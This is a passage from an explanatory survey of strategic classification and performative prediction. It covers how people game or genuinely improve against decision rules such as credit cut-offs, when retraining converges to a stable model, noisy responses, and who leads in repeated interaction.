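Improvement can make it easier for an institution to classify people correctly. Suppose past records show that everyone with a skill of 6 or more is qualified and everyone at 5.5 or less is not, so the true standard lies somewhere in between. An ordinary classifier may misjudge people in that gap. But if people can raise their real skill by half a point, a cut-off of 6 produces no mistakes, because everyone in the gap moves up to 6 and is then certainly qualified. Attias and colleagues show in *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) that a finite sample is enough for zero error in several such cases, which is impossible in the standard theory. But learning can also be harder with improving agents than with gaming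 ones, as Sharma and Sun point out in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025).

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that an agent who moves to new features has the same chance of a good outcome as people who had those features all along. With a single feature, the best cut-off then lies between the naive one, which ignores all responses, and the gaming-proof one, which assumes that nobody improves. With many features, the number of examples needed to learn a good linear rule grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, provided the institution knows how features affect outcomes. If it has to estimate this, any error in the estimate weakens the guarantee.

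Shrivastava and colleagues prove that the best gaming-proof classifier makes no more errors than the best naive one, even when people really do improve. This result is useful to an institution that can't estimate well how much people improve. For example, the hypothetical lender's applicants repay with a probability of a tenth of their score. If raising the score also raises that probability, the naive cut-off of 5 is right 73% of the time and the gaming-proof cut-off of 7 is right 77% of the time, because applicants who climb to 7 repay 70% of the time, while those who climb only to 5 repay half the time.

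In a test on American census data about income, an ordinary classifier had an error rate of 40.6%, a gaming-proof one 19.5%, and one trained to expect improvement 6.4%. The guarantee covers the best possible classifiers but not necessarily trained ones, and on law-school data the gaming-proof classifier had an error rate of 30%, against about 5% for the ordinary one. The improvements were simulated under the model's assumption, which Miller and colleagues warn against inferring from past data. For example, if good programmers simply contribute more to open-source projects, a weak programmer won't acquire their skill by starting to contribute.

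### Effort under uncertainty

People may also be unsure what a rule rewards. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models an agent who has only a probabilistic belief about the classifier, or about how one feature affects another. The agent looks for the lowest-cost effort that gives a high enough chance of passing. With full information and costs proportional to effort, the agent does best by putting all effort into the feature with the best return. Under uncertainty, spreading effort across features can be better. When costs are quadratic and the uncertainties about different features are independent, effort on a feature rises with its expected contribution and falls with the variance of that contribution.

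Their case study concerns heart disease. A doctor's classifier uses only diabetes, high blood lipids, high blood pressure and obesity, but the doctor would rather see patients change their diet, exercise, smoking and drinking than rely on medical treatment. The simulated patients put much of their effort into lifestyle even though the classifier doesn't measure it, because one change of habit improves several conditions at once. As they become less certain about the classifier, they shift towards treating the conditions directly, because a habit that affects four conditions carries the uncertainty about all four. Secrecy can therefore discourage the effort the institution most wants, which is another argument against keeping rules secret. The size of the effect is unknown, because the researchers derived the strength of each causal link from how far experts agreed that the link was causal,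 which doesn't measure how strong it is.

Encouraging the right effort fairly across different kinds of people can also reduce accuracy. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) gives theoretical bounds on this trade-off and demonstrates it on real datasets.

### Promotion ladders

If gaming takes less effort than improvement and works equally well, an agent who faces a single decision will game. Repeated decisions can change this, because real skill still helps the agent in later rounds. Harris, Heidari and Wu extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to several rounds in *Stateful Strategic Regression* (2021) and found that an evaluator can encourage a wider range of behaviour when effort accumulates.

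Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, apply the idea to a ladder of tests with rising standards and rewards. An agent moves up a level after passing, moves down after failing, and stays put after an inconclusive result. A unit of improvement costs c⁺, and a unit of gaming costs less, c⁻. A fraction γ of the agent's skill carries over to the next round, and the agent values next round's rewards at a fraction β of today's. Improving now saves effort later, so its effective cost falls to (1 − βγ)c⁺. If that is still above c⁻, no ladder can make the agent improve. With β = γ = 0.8 and c⁺ = 0.8, the effective cost is 0.288, so improving can be worthwhile even if gaming costs 0.4.

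Fading skill normally limits how high someone can climb through honest effort. But higher levels may also bring better opportunities to learn, which the model represents as a boost of δ for each level above the first. Huang and colleagues prove that if rewards are high enough and gaming isn't too easy, an agent can climb to any height through honest effort alone on a ladder with steps of δ/(1 − γ). With steps of this size, the boost exactly replaces the skill that fades. Higher steps would require the agent to keep working just to stay in place, while lower ones would let it cheat to get promoted and then rely on the boost to make up the missing skill.

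In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study a related model in which promotion is random and agents look only one round ahead. They compare agents who never game with agents who never improve, and derive conditions on the thresholds under which the honest agents do better in the long run, even though each unit of effort reduces their utility more.

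A ladder can fail badly if its designer is too optimistic. Huang and colleagues simulated their first model with starting skills taken from the distribution of American credit scores. When the designer overestimated skill retention by 10%, the institution lost 82% of its payoff and the agents ended up only gaming. Underestimating retention by 30% reduced the payoff by only 0.2%. Overestimating by 10% how much people care about the future reduced it by about a third. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that people forget quickly and are impatient.

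## How strategic classification fits inside performative prediction

Every model so far starts from people who weigh the benefit of acceptance against the cost of changing their data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) starts from the data instead. Its framework, which dates from 2020, covers any prediction that influences what it predicts, even when nobody is gaming it. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a navigation service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it.

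### Optimal and stable models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, such as the weights in a credit score or a lender's cut-off. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the data.

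A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. An institution can check stability by collecting data under its current model and refitting, but it can't check optimality this way because data collected under one model don't show how people would react to another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model always fit it, though a better model may exist.

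Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction partly fulfils itself. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts 75% when X is +1, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its probabilities are wrong, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the outcome more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

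### The reduction

Strategic classification is the special case in which best responses generate the data. To draw one record from D(θ):

1. Draw a person with features x and label y from the original population.
2. Compute the person's best response to the model with parameters θ.
3. Output the changed features with the old label.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, performative risk is the classifier's error rate after people have gamed it. The institution in the 2016 game minimises this error rate, so its choice at the Stackelberg equilibrium is the performative optimum.

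Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) point out in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that the stable models correspond to Nash equilibria, in which the rule is already the best fit to the data people submit. An appendix to Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, instead equates Nash equilibrium with performative optimality, but that holds only if the optimum is also stable.

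Performative prediction doesn't require a cost function or rational agents, and it lets outcomes change as well as features. If a school predicts that a pupil will drop out and then helps the pupil, the features stay the same and the outcome changes. Models of improvement also fit, with a third step that updates the label.

Kehrenberg and colleagues call strategic classification "arguably the most commonly considered mechanism" for performative prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, list it as one of six kinds of feedback loop and describe it as acting mainly on features. But gaming also changes how the features relate to the outcome. For the hypothetical lender, an applicant's probability of repaying is a tenth of their original score. Applicants with a score of 7 repay 70% of the time before gaming, but once applicants game a cut-off of 7, those with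 a recorded score of 7 repay only 60% of the time.

### When retraining settles down

Institutions usually deal with shifting data by retraining. Repeated risk minimization is the idealised form: deploy a model, let people react, fit the best model to the new data, deploy that one, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters.
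- The loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least γ.
- The distribution map has a sensitivity ε below γ/β. Moving the parameters by a distance d then shifts the data by at most εd, where the shift is the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

If two models are a distance d apart, the data they induce differ by at most εd, so the loss gradients on the two datasets differ by at most βεd. Since the loss has curvature of at least γ, the parameters that best fit each dataset differ by at most βεd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance to the stable model. With a factor of ½, ten rounds bring the model about a thousand times closer.

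Retraining may not converge if any one of the conditions fails. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes y equal to εθ for some positive ε. This loss is linear in θ, so it is not strongly convex. If θ is positive, y is positive, and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

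The stable model also comes close to the optimum. In strategic classification, its performative risk exceeds that of the Stackelberg equilibrium by at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ, where L_z and L_θ bound how fast the loss changes with the data and the parameters. This bound shrinks as people react less. Finding the optimum directly can be much harder, because performative risk can be concave even when all three conditions hold, and gradient descent may then lead to the wrong end of the parameter range.

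### A credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a Kaggle credit dataset of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. They let simulated borrowers change 3 of 10 features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. Borrowers wanted a low predicted risk but faced a penalty that grew with the square of the change. Their best response was x′ = x − εθ on those three features, so ε determines both how far borrowers shift their features and how sensitive the data are to the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large.

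The theorem explains only part of this. In the simulation, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. Only one tested value, 0.01, met this condition. A variant that takes a single gradient step per round also converged for small ε, although its stricter condition never held. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary for data like these, even though no weaker bound on ε would work in every case.

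The simulated gaming was also milder than in the 2016 game. All borrowers shifted by the same amount in the same direction, so the deployed model ranked them in the same order as before. There was no cut-off that some borrowers could reach and others gave up on. Field evidence is scarce too. Most experiments add a formula for people's reactions to an existing dataset, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of real models.

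### Retraining the lender

The lender makes yes-or-no decisions, which the theorem doesn't cover. As before, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and applicants will raise theirs by up to 2 points. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 5, adjusts it in steps of 0.1 points, and keeps it if no other cut-off fits better.

Applicants who game their way up to exactly 5 repay too rarely to be worth accepting, so the lender raises the cut-off to 5.1. Applicants then game their way up to 5.1, where they repay 41% of the time, and the lender raises the cut-off again. After ten rounds the cut-off reaches 6, the lowest Nash cut-off. The applicants who game their way up to 6 repay half the time, and the lender stops raising the cut-off.

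The optimum, 7, is also a Nash cut-off and therefore stable, but retraining from below stops at the first stable point it reaches. Starting too high doesn't help, because with a cut-off of 8, applicants with scores between 5 and 6 give up and keep their scores. They repay more than half the time, so the best-fitting cut-off drops to 5, and retraining raises it again from there. Retraining therefore leaves the lender slightly less accurate than at the optimum, but with a lower social burden.

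Even this result can fail if just one applicant in a hundred never adjusts. The cut-off climbs to 6 as before, but the data now include a few applicants with unaltered scores between 5 and 6, who repay more than half the time. Accepting the applicants bunched at 6 neither helps nor hurts the lender, so the best fit is a cut-off of 5. It then drops to 5, climbs back to 6 and drops again, indefinitely. If half the applicants never adjust, the cut-off reaches only 5.8 before it falls.

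Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, for any single score that rises with the probability of a good outcome, no cut-off is stable if some people never adjust and the rest best respond. In the lender's case, the lender would lower a cut-off above 5 to accept the honest applicants just below it, but would raise a cut-off of 5 because of gaming.

The cause is the accept-or-reject error, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and so is neither smooth nor strongly convex. The shift in the data isn't too large, since a small change in the lender's cut-off moves the distribution of scores by only 0.4 times as much when everyone best responds. An institution can train on a smooth substitute, as in the credit simulation, but the theorem then guarantees a stable point only for the substitute.

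### Applicants who miss the cut-off

Jagadeesan and colleagues blame the assumption that people best respond perfectly. If people did, they would either move exactly to the cut-off or stay where they were, so the data would have a spike at the cut-off and a gap just below it. Real data seldom look like this. American credit scores from 2003 show no break at 620, then a common cut-off for prime loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp show no significant break at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. Scores on New York's high-school exit exams did have spikes at the pass marks, but teachers had created them by adjusting scores, and the spikes disappeared after grading reforms.

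In a field experiment in Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues paid people if an app guessed that they had high incomes. Participants who saw the formula tended to change their behaviour in the direction it rewarded, but their responses varied widely.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model called noisy response, in which each person best responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. If the lender's cut-off is 7, an applicant who thinks it is 6.8 may stop there and fail, while one who thinks it is 7.3 may go further than necessary. These errors smooth out the spike of applicants at the cut-off and fill the gap below it. A locally stable rule then exists, even if some people never adjust. No small change to such a rule would make it perform better on the data the original rule produces. In simulations, the rule also swung much less from one retraining to the next.

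The choice of model affects how strict the institution should be. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider populations in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth and lowering the cut-off never causes anyone to lose acceptance. Among these populations, the institution's best cut-off is highest when everyone best-responds perfectly, and so is the resulting social burden. An institution that wrongly assumes perfect gaming can therefore lose accuracy and burden qualified people unnecessarily. To use noisy response instead, it has to know how large people's errors are, which it could estimate by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is.

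### Who moves first

D(θ) describes the data once people have finished reacting, however long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a new forecast, while loan applicants may need years to learn how to respond to a new model. If an institution retrains before people have finished reacting, D(θ) does not describe the data it trains on.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the slower side effectively moves first. If a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers rewrite their messages once a week, they do better with messages that will still get through after the filter adapts than with messages that only beat today's filter. Drivers on ride-hailing platforms have done something similar by logging off together, so that the pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares.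 Under suitable conditions, learning on both sides results in the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads. Repeated risk minimization has no leader in this sense, because the institution waits for people to react but never anticipates their reaction.

Both sides can gain when the agents lead. In one example, an institution uses linear regression, the true coefficients have length 1, and all agents can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise their predicted outcomes. The further they shift, the smaller the best-fitting weights. If the institution leads, agents shift by the full 2 units and raise their predictions by 0.4. If the agents lead, they shift by only 1 unit, which keeps the weights larger and raises their predictions by 0.5. The institution's loss, excluding unavoidable error from random noise, falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

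This example relies on a regression with no intercept, since all agents shift by the same amount and an intercept could subtract that shift. Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression when only unqualified agents can move. They prove that neither side does worse if the agents lead, and in simulations both sides did better with the agents leading when agents could move far and few were qualified.

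### What performative risk leaves out

Performative risk includes only prediction loss. If the lender's loans became twice as valuable to applicants and each extra point cost twice as much, applicants would make the same moves as before. D(θ) and the performative risk of every cut-off would stay the same, but the social burden would double. An institution could add the burden to its loss, but it would need to know how much it cost people to change their records, which the altered records don't show.

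Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, the largest average change that a firm can cause in people's data. Measuring average change doesn't capture the burden, however. The lender's applicants move by 0.2 points on average whether the cut-off is 5, 6 or 7, while the burden more than doubles between 5 and 7.

Performative risk also doesn't depend on whether people respond by studying or by cheating, except where this affects how well the model predicts. D(θ) includes outcomes, but the risk measures only how well the model predicts them, so improving them does not in itself lower the risk. If a lender's interest rates drove every borrower to default and its model predicted exactly that, the model's performative risk would be zero.
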